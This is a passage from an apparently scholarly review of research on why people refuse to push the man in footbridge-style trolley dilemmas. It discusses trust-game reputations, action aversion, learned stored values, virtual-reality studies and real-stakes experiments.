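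So people distrust someone who would push mostly because of what he is prepared to do to somebody, rather than from a general dislike of people who count consequences. How much the impartial answer harms a person's reputation also depends on the relationship. Everett and his co-authors suspected in 2016 that the same might be true of sacrifices, since people look for warmth in a loved one but may care more about competence in a lawyer.

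### Trusting people who agree

Across trust games with different dilemmas, participants trusted refusers more when more of the participants would themselves refuse. The refuser received 23 points more than the other person where 73 percent refused, but 13 points less where only 25 percent did. Participants might simply have trusted whoever agreed with them.

In 2016, Everett and his co-authors rejected the explanation that people trust those who share their moral judgment. Participants who would push did not send significantly more money to a fellow pusher, and in the version with hypothetical payments they even expected the refuser to return more. Among those who saw nothing at all wrong with pushing, 35 percent would still have preferred to play with the refuser.

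Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found much more support for it. Their 930 participants each played eight games with partners who had answered a version of a hospital dilemma. Gas is leaking into a room with three or ten patients, and the ventilation system would send it into a room where one soldier is on guard. The researchers varied whether the gas was deadly, whether saving the patients required an act, whether the soldier was part of the means, and whether the doctor had caused the leak. None of these factors mattered nearly as much as whether the participant and partner agreed. Participants who would sacrifice the soldier gave 2.7 more of their 10 credits to a partner who would do the same than to one who would refuse. Those who would refuse gave 1.5 more to a partner who would also refuse. Since most participants favoured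 the sacrifice, refusers were at a disadvantage overall.

The two sets of results are easier to compare if we separate a preference for refusers from a preference for people who agree. Let b be the extra trust an observer gives someone for refusing, and a the extra trust he gives anyone who shares his view. An observer who would refuse then trusts the refuser more by b + a, and an observer who would sacrifice trusts him more by b − a, which can be negative. If r is the share of observers who would refuse, the refuser's average advantage is

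b + a(2r − 1)

In the hospital dilemma, b + a was 1.5 credits and b − a was −2.7, so a was about 2.1 and b about −0.6. Apart from agreement, participants slightly preferred the partner who would make the sacrifice. On the footbridge, Everett and his co-authors found b − a close to zero, so a and b were roughly equal and the average advantage was about 2rb. An advantage of 23 points with 73 percent refusing implies that b was about 16 points. If only half of observers refused, roughly as in the 42-country survey, the penalty for pushing would fall from 23 points to 16, and it would keep shrinking as pushing became more acceptable.

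Refusers' advantage might even reverse. Bostyn and colleagues reexamined a pilot study of 272 people that included the footbridge and found that participants who would push trusted other pushers more. In that sample a was larger than b, so refusers would lose their advantage if they became rare enough.

The hospital study has several limitations. Participants gave their own opinion on nearly the same dilemma after every game, so by the second partner they had already taken a side. That may have made agreement seem unusually important. Nobody in the story touches the soldier, either. Even in the version where he is part of the means, the only change is that the alarm prompts him to start the ventilation himself. Bostyn and his co-authors also point out that adjusting for participants' own views can hide the effect of a feature that changes those views.

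Participants' impressions of a person's character match the majority view less closely than the money they send that person. One dilemma in Rom's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, is about smothering a baby whose crying would lead soldiers to a group of hidden townspeople. Of the 100 participants who answered it, 72 accepted the smothering. Yet 100 others, who read about a student called Brad, rated him a full point less warm on a seven-point scale when he accepted it than when he rejected it. They also rated him less moral. In the first version of the soldier case, too, participants considered the person who refused more moral but sent more money to the person who would end the soldier's suffering.

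### Predictability

People may dislike pushers partly because they can't tell what a pusher will do next. Someone who never sacrifices anybody is easier to predict than someone who may do almost anything if it saves more lives. *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,457 Americans and 81 Dani, members of a traditional society in Papua, who heard about a falling tree instead of a trolley. Both groups considered a person who sacrificed one for five less predictable and less moral than a person who let the five come to harm.

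The published version of this research, summarised in Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021), adds that when the researchers made the person who sacrificed seem more predictable, participants considered him no less moral than the refuser. Observers may therefore object less to the sacrifice than to the uncertainty about where he would stop. Turpin said in an interview for PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* that it is not yet clear what participants understand by "predictable". The word seems to cover several things, especially consistent behaviour. Some participants may have used it as praise, to mean something close to "reliable".

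### Whether refusers deserve the trust

In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) compared refusers' reputation with their behaviour to see whether observers were right about them or merely prejudiced in their favour. They chose the trapdoor dilemma because it involves using a man as a means without the added shock of a physical assault.

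In the first experiment, 168 people decided whether to send 20 cents to someone whose answer to the trapdoor case they knew. If they sent it, the recipient got 60 cents. Another 72 people answered the trapdoor case themselves and then decided how much of the 60 cents to return. In the second experiment, 695 people guessed how much of 20 cents someone would give to a stranger who could do nothing in return, and 146 others made that decision.

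| | Refusers | People who would open the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Money sent to them | 69% | 58% |
| Money they returned | 33% | 34% |
| Gift that others expected from them | 30% | 24% |
| Gift they made | 22% | 24% |

People who refused to push had a better reputation in both experiments, but the results didn't show that they deserved it. The comparison of actual returns involved only 72 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. The second experiment's result is also less certain, because the statistics reported for its test of the guesses are the same as those in the first, evidently by mistake.

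Capraro and colleagues describe a similar study that used hypothetical games. People who refused to push were again no more trustworthy than others in a trust game. But in a game where four people decide how much to contribute to a common pot, observers expected refusers to contribute more, and refusers did contribute more.

All of these games measure generosity with small sums, and none tests whether a player would sacrifice someone, which is what people who hear a footbridge answer have most reason to worry about. A person who refuses to push and keeps his 20 cents may still be safer to be around. The association that Kahane and colleagues found between mild psychopathic traits and tolerance of instrumental harm gives observers some reason for caution, although most people who would push are surely not psychopaths.

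### What people expect others to think

Reputation can influence a person's answer in the moment only if he has some idea of how others will judge it. Rom's research on the baby dilemma shows that people do. Rom asked some participants to rate themselves after answering, and others to predict how an observer would rate them.

| Average warmth rating (1 to 7) | After refusing | After accepting the smothering |
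|---|---|---|
| Participants rating themselves | 5.69 | 5.12 |
| Participants predicting an observer's rating | 5.16 | 3.36 |
| Observers rating Brad | 5.00 | 4.03 |

Participants who accepted the smothering expected to seem cold, perhaps colder than observers would have found them. They thought of themselves as fairly warm, so they were not just projecting their opinion of themselves. The comparison is rough because only 14 of those who made predictions had refused, and because participants chose their own answers, so those who accepted could differ from those who refused in how harshly they expect to be judged about anything. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* likewise found that people associate refusal with warmth and sacrifice with competence, and that they expect a warm person to refuse.

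Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, measured how much approval people expect for the act itself. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how many people out of 100 would find it morally acceptable to act in a switch case and a footbridge case. Both groups expected more than half of people to accept pulling the lever and fewer than half to accept pushing. Participants evidently knew that pushing would be the less popular choice, which they would have to know for reputation to explain the dilemma.

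But in both groups, participants were less willing to act than their estimates of other people's approval would suggest. If they had adopted what they took to be the common view, the two figures should have been about the same. Jiang and Harvey suggest that people like to see themselves as kinder and more trustworthy than average, and so hold themselves to a stricter standard. People may also care more about those who would be appalled than about those who would approve.

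English and Chinese participants gave similar estimates of what others would accept, yet the Chinese participants were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey think Chinese participants may give more weight to other people's disapproval, but they call this speculative and did not measure it. It would explain little about pushing, because the two groups differed clearly over the lever and hardly at all over the push. If the Chinese participants were less willing to act because they cared more about other people's opinions, that concern narrowed the gap between pulling the lever and pushing.

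### Answers in public and in private

Comparing public with private answers tests more directly whether people adjust to their audience. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven studies. In some of them, the situation favoured either warmth or competence, and participants shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, towards whichever choice would make the better impression.

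Concern for reputation can therefore lead people to accept a sacrifice as well as to refuse one. Rom also describes an experiment by Lucas and Livingstone in which participants were more willing to accept harm if they had socialised with others beforehand. They may have felt less need to prove they were friendly because they had already shown it. In other experiments she cites, people moved towards the answers of those who spoke before them. Bostyn and Roets argued in 2016 that this pressure is stronger when the others refuse the sacrifice.

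The best-known result on observation is less secure. In *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas*, Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) told 24 Korean students that two experimenters in the next cubicle would watch and record their answers, supposedly because of a technical fault. They told another 24 that their answers would be encrypted and anonymous. The observed students refused more often, especially in dilemmas involving direct bodily harm. They also took longer and felt less confident. A pretest had found no significant difference between the groups.

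If this result held up, an audience would widen the gap between how people judge the push and the lever. But in 2026 Szumowska and colleagues published a replication that FORRT's *Social observation increases deontological judgments in moral dilemmas* lists as failed. The effect of observation did not differ significantly between types of dilemma, and the reported statistics imply that the replication had about three times as many participants as the original. *You can't judge me!* also reports that observers in virtual environments did not influence moral judgments, although people may not care much what a virtual observer thinks.

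People seem able to tailor their answers when they know what their audience wants, but merely being watched has no reliable effect on whether they refuse to push. Most surveys in which people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing are anonymous. Deliberate concern for reputation is therefore unlikely to cause the gap between the two cases, though it can widen it in conversation or in a classroom show of hands.

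### Partner choice as the origin of the refusal

Reputation could also have had an effect much earlier. According to the partner-choice hypothesis, refusing to push became intuitive because people disposed to refuse attracted more and better partners.

People choose partners by their reputation for cooperation. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) review evidence that hunter-gatherers often prefer a generous hunting partner to the most skilful one, that online buyers favour sellers known to be honest, and that many players in economic games would rather team up with someone fair than someone rich. The additional claim is that refusing to sacrifice people also makes someone attractive as a partner.

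Everett and his co-authors connect the reputation of people who refuse to push with a theoretical result about "cooperating without looking". Suppose that a friend always checks what he would gain by betraying you before he decides to help. Even if he has helped every time so far, you can infer that some gain would be large enough to make him betray you. A friend who never checks is more valuable, and someone who refuses to push without counting the lives at stake looks like that kind of friend. Refusal can remain a useful signal only if insincere people find it hard to fake. It might depend on a real aversion to harm, which is difficult to produce at will. Or strict principles might do more harm to a dishonest person, who will sooner or later break them and look like a hypocrite, while a flexible morality would have left him an excuse.

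The hypothesis predicts both the trust penalty for pushing and its near absence for the lever. But we would find the same penalty if the refusal had some other origin. Suppose people came to condemn pushing because it provoked revenge, or because each of them learned as a child that shoving people ends badly. They would then distrust anyone who approved of it, as they distrust people who approve of other things they consider wrong, and this distrust would be a result of the condemnation, not its cause.

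The part of the penalty that comes from people favoring those who agree with them is especially weak evidence for the hypothesis, because it exists only where people already have a view. It could help keep refusal common once most people refuse, but it would also help keep acceptance of pushing common where most people accept it. For the hypothesis to hold, even people who would push must prefer those who refuse. Everett and his co-authors found signs of this preference in the footbridge case, though it might only mean that those participants also felt some revulsion at pushing and overrode it in their own answers.

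A few cents more in an online game also do not establish an evolutionary advantage. The benefits of being chosen as a partner would have to outweigh the disadvantages of refusing, children would have to acquire the disposition from their parents in some way, and partners in the distant past would have to have had similar preferences. The Dani results show that the preference for refusers is not peculiar to Americans, but they do not show how old it is. If refusers are no better as partners, as the results from Capraro and his co-authors suggest, people gained nothing by choosing them, and the preference should have faded over time. A defender can reply that choosing refusers helped people avoid companions who might sacrifice them, a benefit that trust games do not measure.

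The hypothesis is consistent with people refusing to push in private as well. Someone who refused to harm others only while being watched would be a dangerous partner, so partner choice would tend to favour people who are averse to pushing even when nobody will ever know.

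## Aversion to pushing that does not depend on expected consequences

Many people would feel uneasy about stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a stage knife, even though they know the blade retracts. This is an example of action aversion, a reluctance to perform a type of act that does not depend on expecting a bad result this time. Outcome aversion is distress at the harm itself, such as the victim's pain. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that earlier theories of moral judgement concentrated on outcomes, for instance on empathy with victims, and that aversion to acts also strongly influences these judgements.

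Action aversion is an alternative to explanations based on consequences, since a respondent may refuse simply because he cannot bear to shove a man off a bridge. Expected deaths leave much of the refusal unexplained, but many other things could explain the rest, so this alone is not evidence for action aversion. Its defenders have to show that people are averse to acts they know are harmless, and that this aversion affects what they say about pushing.

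### Stress during harmless violence

Cushman, Gray and colleagues recruited 108 people for *Simulating Murder* (2012), a study of "pretend actions". One group performed five simulated acts of violence, most on a research assistant. They hit his shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Each time, the experimenter stressed that nobody would be harmed. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

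The researchers measured how strongly participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow, which they calculated as 80 times the average arterial pressure divided by the heart's output. Resistance rises when the vessels narrow, and psychologists associate this with negative stress. The table shows the average change from a resting baseline.

| | While thinking about the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
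| Performed the violence | 75 | 47 |
| Watched the violence | 34 | 10 |
| Made non-violent movements | 29 | −28 |

The difference appeared in the first minute of waiting, before anyone had done or seen anything. Resistance rose by about 90 in the people who were going to perform the violence and by about 30 in each of the other groups.

If the stress came from picturing a smashed shin, watching should have been about as stressful as swinging the hammer, because the imagined injury is the same. This comparison is the best part of the experiment, but it does not rule out every worry about consequences. Someone who swings a hammer at a man's leg has to hit the pipe and not the knee, and he may wonder what the others think of him. A spectator has neither concern. Performers and spectators also reported about equally strong negative feelings, so they differed only in how their blood vessels responded.

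The connection with moral judgement is weaker. Participants with stronger stress reactions were afterwards less willing to accept sacrifices in five dilemmas, with a correlation of −0.32 among the 71 people who had usable data. In another experiment, participants who were more stressed by counting backwards in sevens found it less acceptable to push someone out of a sinking lifeboat (−0.31). However, only 51 of 108 participants had usable data, and the relation disappeared when they had to answer yes or no. Since mental arithmetic is not violent, the result suggests that easily stressed people refuse more often, which is less specific than an aversion to violent acts.

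### Discomfort at acts and at suffering

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, measured the two aversions separately. They asked people how much it would upset them to do harmless things that look violent, such as shooting at a consenting friend behind bulletproof glass, and how much it would upset them to witness suffering, such as someone stepping on broken glass. The participants also rated how wrong it was to harm one person to save several in dilemmas like the footbridge case. The table shows how closely each kind of discomfort correlated with these ratings.

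| Experiment | Participants | Discomfort at acts | Discomfort at suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one session | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dilemmas answered two to three years earlier | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Each person rated only acts or only suffering | 73 in each group | 0.49 | 0.15 |

In the first experiment, participants rated the upsetting items just before reading the dilemmas, which may have influenced their answers. The other two experiments reduced this problem, and discomfort at suffering then predicted little. In the second experiment, it added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for discomfort at acts.

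These figures may understate the importance of outcome aversion. Someone dies in a sacrificial dilemma whatever the agent does, so a person who hates suffering has a reason to spare the one and a reason to rescue the five. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may cancel out. Reynolds and Conway (2018) replied in *Not Just Bad Actions* that concern about bad outcomes contributes to the condemnation of harm in these dilemmas.

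Miller and his co-authors avoided the difficulty in their last experiment by having only one victim, a terminally ill man who asks another man to kill him. The researchers listed 23 methods, including a pill, a pillow and a shot in the head. One group of participants rated how wrong each killing would be, another how much the victim would suffer, and a third how much it would upset them to act out the killing in a film, where nobody could get hurt. Wrongness correlated at 0.68 with suffering and 0.66 with discomfort at acting the killing out. Suffering and discomfort were nearly unrelated to each other, and together they explained 79 percent of the variation in wrongness between methods.

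John consents and dies in every version, so the methods differ much less in their results than pushing differs from doing nothing. The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people dislike acting out a killing because they already think such killings are wrong. People judged killings that caused more suffering to be more wrong, but they did not find them more upsetting to act out, as we would expect if moral judgement produced the discomfort.

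Miller and his co-authors suggest that we judge another person's act partly by imagining how it would feel to perform it. If so, onlookers who have nothing to fear may condemn Carl's push because they would hate to do it themselves.

None of this explains why people accept pulling the lever. Another experiment compared the two types of dilemma and found that discomfort with the acts correlated with condemnation at 0.38 in the footbridge type and 0.31 in the switch type. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed an outlier or added data from the previous experiment. But correlations across people are a poor test here, because pushing could feel worse than pulling a lever to everybody, so it is better to change the act andompare people's judgments.

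### Bodily force and harm as a means

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) gave each participant one of four footbridge cases. A bystander could push a workman with his hands, push him with a pole, or open a trapdoor under him using either a nearby switch or a more distant one. Participants rated how acceptable the action was on a nine-point scale. They rated pushing with hands and pushing with the pole about the same, and the distance of the switch made no clear difference. But they rated using the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Muscular force therefore seems to matter more than touching the man or standing next to him.

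The researchers also addressed the objection that people doubt whether a body would stop a trolley. They excluded the 31 people who said they could not or would not suspend disbelief, and asked the others how likely it was that the real results would be as described, better or worse. People who expected worse results gave lower ratings, but the effect of force remained after adjusting for these expectations, so it is hard to dismiss the effect as doubt about whether the plan would work.

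Ninety-one other people read about a speedboat that must lose weight to save five drowning swimmers. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), they rated pushing a passenger out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him out with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he falls off the back 3.3.

Force made no such difference when the death was a side effect. In one case, Joe knocks a man off a narrow footbridge while running across it to reach a switch. People found this about as acceptable as turning a trolley onto a loop. If Joe had to push the man aside to get past, they found the push less acceptable than the collision or either of two loop cases. A reanalysis of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study gave a similar pattern on the seven-point scale.

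| | Without bodily force | With bodily force |
|---|---|---|
| Death is a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Death is a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Using the victim as a means lowered the average rating by 0.67 points without force and by 1.61 points with it. This complicates the aversion account, because if people simply recoiled from knocking a man off a bridge, the collision should have troubled them too. Perhaps they think of the collision as running rather than as an attack. Greene and colleagues propose that people mentally check their plans for harm they intend to cause with their own muscles. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) provides some support for an emotional reaction to bodily force and intention. Both were among the factors that affected how aroused people felt in its set of 46 dilemmas.

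Greene has since called the theory incomplete and notes that it cannot explain why people find the loop more acceptable than the trapdoor, since both use a man as a means and neither requires a push. The theory also does not easily explain why people feel uncomfortable firing a fake gun, because a trigger is a kind of switch.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022), the largest test so far, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Bodily force lowered the ratings in all three groups of countries. In the trolley version, they fell by 0.59 points on the nine-point scale in Western countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.85 in Eastern ones. The evidence that force matters more when the death is a means was strong only in the West. The uncertain result in the East means little, because only 323 people remained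 in that analysis instead of the planned 1,800. The main analyses excluded about four-fifths of all participants, mostly people who already knew such dilemmas, but the effect of force also appeared when everyone was included.

Force therefore has a real but fairly small effect nearly everywhere researchers have looked. In the trust-game studies by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, refusals rose by 34 percentage points from the lever to the trapdoor and by 12 more from the trapdoor to the push, so roughly a quarter of the total increase came with the push itself. An aversion only to the bodily movement cannot explain the rest.

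### How an act keeps a bad value

Greene thinks the most promising explanation of such reactions is a theory that Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed in 2013. It comes from research on how animals and people learn which acts are worth performing. In model-free learning, a person stores a value for a type of act based on how such acts have turned out before. In model-based planning, the person uses what they know about the present situation to predict the act's consequences, and values the act accordingly.

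Using a stored value is faster and takes less effort than planning, but a stored value changes only with experience, while planning adjusts immediately to new facts. Rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food often keep pressing when they are no longer hungry, whereas rats with less training tend to stop. The heavily trained rats seem to rely on the stored value of pressing rather than the present value of food.

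A simple rule for updating a stored value is

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a boy starts with no feelings about pushing people, so pushing has a value of 0 for him. Whenever he pushes another child, the child cries and an adult scolds him, which together count as a result of −8. If the learning rate is 0.5, the value of pushing falls to −4 after the first push, −6 after the second, −7 after the third and −7.5 after the fourth. By now he dislikes the thought of pushing someone even when he doesn't think of tears or scolding.

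Years later he reads the footbridge case and accepts all its details as true. Planning gives the push a value of +4 because it saves four lives on balance. Suppose his overall inclination to push is the sum of the planned and stored values, and he pushes if the sum is above zero.

| Act | Planned value | Stored value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one man to save five | +4 | −7.5 | −3.5 |
| Pull the lever to save five | +4 | 0 | +4 |
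| Push one man to save nine | +8 | −7.5 | +0.5 |
| Push an actor onto a soft mat | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the present outcome can change from bad to good while the stored value stays at −7.5, because reading that the push will save five people is not the same as pushing someone and seeing it end well. The man therefore refuses, and he would also feel uncomfortable pushing the actor, much as Cushman's participants felt uncomfortable with their rubber knives. Consequences still matter to him, since he would push to save nine. Doubts about whether the push will work would lower its planned value and make him more reluctant.

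The lever has a stored value of 0 because people often flip switches with no regular effect on anyone else. Miller and colleagues make the same point about doing nothing, which involves no particular movement that could become associated with harm. But pushing, punching and kicking regularly make somebody cry out. The model can thus explain why people judge acts more harshly than omissions, and bodily force more harshly than mechanical force, without assuming that they hold a principle about either distinction.

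Hardly anyone has pushed a person off a bridge, so the aversion has to carry over from milder cases or from what people have seen others do. Resemblance to familiar violence seems to matter. Miller and his co-authors describe an experiment by Dillon and Cushman in which people's blood pressure rose more when they considered pulling a trigger in the usual way than with a string, even though the pretended injury was the same.

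They also draw on a proposal by the psychologist James Blair that people first come to find violent acts unpleasant because victims show signs of distress. On this view, a person needs some sensitivity to others' pain to acquire the aversion, but can later feel the aversion without thinking of anyone's pain. Someone with little such sensitivity should find pushing easier. Patil (2015), in *Trait psychopathy and utilitarian moral judgement*, accordingly treats action aversion as a link between psychopathic traits and a willingness to make the sacrifice.

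The bad feeling may come from the act itself or from an image of an injured victim that the thought of pushing calls up. Miller and his co-authors leave this open. If the image is the cause, harm still plays a part in the reaction, but as an association rather than as an expected result.

### Railton and Greene on learned intuitions

*To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) describes the philosopher Peter Railton's 2017 argument that people learn to model situations, including what the agents in them are like and what is likely to happen. Railton considers this much better than a crude dislike of pushing. An intuition that pushing is wrong could then reflect the sort of person who would push and the risks of having him around.

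Railton supported this with new cases. In one, you could save five workers by beckoning to a large man, who would step in front of the trolley and stop it. In another, you could wave the five off the track, but another man would misunderstand and step onto the track. Neither case involves force, yet only 42 percent of his respondents would beckon, while 87 percent would wave. In a third case, you are getting off a bus as a suicide bomber runs towards the door, and you can save five passengers by shoving a large man into him. Most respondents accepted this, although it requires a hard push that kills an innocent person.

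He also asked how people would feel about a roommate who had done these things. After the beckoning, 79 percent would trust the roommate less. After the waving, 68 percent would trust him as much as before. After the push from the bus, 49 percent would trust him more. A fixed aversion to bodily force predicts neither the disapproval of beckoning nor the approval of the push from the bus.

But the evidence is thin, because the respondents were students in Railton's introductory ethics course and the largest group had 45 members. The comparison is also confounded, because the man who dies is a means in the beckoning case and a side effect in the waving case. McHugh and colleagues wrote the two missing combinations and gave all four versions to 305 students in Limerick. The gesture made no difference. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), the average rating was 5.02 when the death was a side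 effect and 3.22 when it was a means. The students also had more trust in a friend who would make the gesture when the death was a side effect.

This rules out the idea that beckoning is especially treacherous, but not Railton's general theory, because a person who uses others as means may well be someone to avoid. The difference is also hard for the two-system model to explain. Waving and beckoning are about equally harmless as movements, and the death toll is the same throughout, so neither the act nor the outcome seems to account for it. A defender could reply, as Miller and his co-authors do, that people attach stored values to abstract categories such as "murder" as well as to movements, and that killing someone as a means fits this category better. That may be true, but a theorist who can choose the category after seeing the answers could make the model fit almost anything.

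In *The Rat-a-Gorical Imperative* (2017), Greene responds to Railton's optimism by accepting that people may learn their intuitions in sophisticated ways, but arguing that the results can only be as good as the experience and training behind them. In ordinary life, shoving a stranger off a bridge saves nobody, and people are right to feel that it is terrible. In the dilemma, the push saves five people. The intuition may therefore be a good judgment of ordinary pushes, but respondents are being asked about an unusual one.

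Much of this disagreement depends on how certain the outcome is. A bystander on a real bridge cannot know that a body will stop the trolley, and a feeling that such acts usually end in disaster would be worth listening to. If the outcome really is certain, the same feeling is a warning about other cases. Railton's point about agents is harder to set aside, since a man who pushes successfully has still shown what he is willing to do. But this is mainly a reason to be careful around him, and not obviously a reason to think that he should have let five people die. The trust games also give some reason to doubt that the warning is accurate, as people who refused the sacrifice returned no more money than others. (Whether such an origin discredits an intuition in ethics is a separate matter.)

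### Pushing in virtual reality

If the movement itself puts people off, they should refuse more often when they have to make it than when they only read about it, but some experiments have found the opposite. In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Kathryn Francis and colleagues reported that people who faced a footbridge-type dilemma in virtual reality made the sacrifice more often than people endorsed it in a written version. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017), they made the push more physical with a robotic device and, in a second experiment, a lifelike sculpture of a person. Participants again sacrificed the man more often than questionnaire answers would suggest.

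This is a serious problem for the simplest aversion account, in which the unpleasantness of the movement decides the answer. Participants may still have found the push unpleasant, since heart rates in the 2016 experiments were higher in the virtual dilemmas than in the written ones. Likewise, all but one of Cushman's participants performed at least some of the actions the experimenter asked for, although the violent ones were stressful. People can evidently feel a strong aversion and act against it, at least when they know that nobody will get hurt.

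Other features of virtual reality may also make people more likely to choose the sacrifice. They can see the five in danger, which makes the benefit more vivid, and being in a simulation somewhat encourages them to act. The written question often asks what is acceptable, and someone might push in virtual reality but still say that it was wrong. Action aversion could therefore influence moral verdicts more than behaviour, though it may also have some effect on behaviour. In *Virtual Morality: Emotion and Action* (2012), Navarrete and colleagues put people in a virtual switch case and found that most chose the outcome with fewer deaths, but that those with stronger bodily arousal were less likely to do so.

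A more informative experiment would keep the victims the same within virtual reality and vary only whether participants push someone or pull a lever. If the gap between the two acts disappeared there, the aversion account would be hard to defend, whatever the overall rate of sacrifice. The learning model also predicts that practice can weaken the aversion. In the example above, a single harmless push onto a mat would raise the stored value from −7.5 to −3.75, just enough for the man to accept the push that saves five. Real aversions presumably fade more slowly. But if people who had repeatedly pushed a dummy off a bridge became more willing to accept the push in the written dilemma, doubts about the trolley and fear of punishment could not easily explain the change, because the practice would have taught them nothing about either.

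## Experiments with real stakes

In a written dilemma, experimenters can only assert that pushing the man will save the five. With real stakes, they can also control the outcome, for example by setting up a machine so that pressing a button always moves a shock from one victim to another, or by arranging a payment that always goes through. This is like making p, q and d actually equal 1 in the inequality for expected deaths. Participants still have to believe the experimenters, but they don't have to accept that a human body can stop a trolley.

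Real stakes can also introduce consequences that an anonymous survey lacks. A participant may have to act in front of an experimenter or the person he is about to hurt, and either may think badly of him. An experiment that removes doubt about the outcome can therefore give participants more reason to worry about reputation or revenge.

### Shocks for mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice because the dilemma requires unwilling victims, and human ones would have had to volunteer. Students at Ghent University first rated ten written dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and found two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out,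 unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the one, and then stayed in the background. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about this situation and said whether they would press the button.

Sixteen percent of the students facing the cages let the timer run out, while 34 percent of those who imagined the situation said they would. The groups also differed in timing, because the second group answered straight after the ten written dilemmas and may still have been thinking about killing people.

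It is less clear that the students believed in the shock. They said afterwards that they had been 55 percent sure, on average, that no shock would come. That is a lot of doubt for an experiment meant to replace a hypothetical choice with a real one, though hindsight may have raised the figure, since the timer had already run out without a shock. Only 12 students had been completely sure there would be no shock, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most of the students also felt very uncomfortable about the decision, which suggests that they took it seriously.

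Doubt about whether the machine is real matters less than doubt about whether a push would work. If s is the chance that the machine is a fake, a student who presses expects 1 − s shocks and a student who does not press expects 5(1 − s). Pressing therefore leads to a fifth as many expected shocks, unless the student is certain that the machine is a fake. By contrast, someone who doubts that a body will stop a trolley expects pushing to save fewer people but to be just as likely to kill the man.

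Students' ratings of the ten written dilemmas predicted what they said they would do about the imaginary mice. A student who rated sacrifices one point more appropriate on the five-point scale had 2.14 times the odds of saying that he would press. For the real cages, the odds of pressing were 1.35 times as high, which was not statistically significant, and neither empathy nor psychopathic traits predicted the choice. Students who approved more of sacrifices did, however, press sooner and with less doubt and discomfort.

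Bostyn and his co-authors suggest that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that students who had pressed often seemed apologetic afterwards. Bostyn thought that people answering hypothetically can pick the most acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. If he is right, surveys overstate how many people would refuse. But the students in the laboratory acted in front of an experimenter, so they had at least as much reason to care about appearances. Their apologies suggest that they pressed despite expecting some disapproval.

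### The 2019 critiques

Evans and Brandt, in one of four commentaries published the following year, questioned the claim that written dilemmas predict imaginary choices but not real ones. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, adding that with their samples, they had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

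The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data by subtracting one rating from the other, as one might to predict a choice between the two. Students with a higher score were somewhat more likely to press the real button (odds ratio 1.56, p = 0.077), and a Bayesian version of the test favoured neither a link nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction gives the same score to someone who finds both options appropriate and someone who finds neither appropriate. A weak link between written dilemmas and the real choice remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, calls the results of the mouse experiments mixed, citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn and colleagues among other work.

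Plunkett and Greene also question whether trolley cases should be judged by how well they predict behaviour. They argue that the cases are useful because they reveal a contrast within most people. Complaining that the cases do not predict behaviour is like complaining that an optical illusion does not predict how well people see. Even if everybody pulled the lever and nobody pushed, the contrast would need explaining. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) add that hypothetical answers show what people think their community's rules are and how they judge others, which they do far more often than they face such choices themselves.

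These are good reasons to keep studying written dilemmas. They also show what the mouse experiment lacks if we want to explain the footbridge case. To test whether unmentioned consequences explain why people judge pulling the lever and pushing the man differently, an experiment with real stakes has to include both kinds of action.

### Meals for children in Uganda

An earlier set of experiments included both. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already tested real trolley problems in which the victims were children in a Ugandan orphanage who stood to lose a meal. Participants could click a switch in an on-screen animation so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. Among British participants, 80 percent clicked it when the meals were real, while 91 percent of those given a hypothetical version said they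 would. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49 and 73 percent. Real stakes made people less likely to click, the opposite of what happened with the mice.

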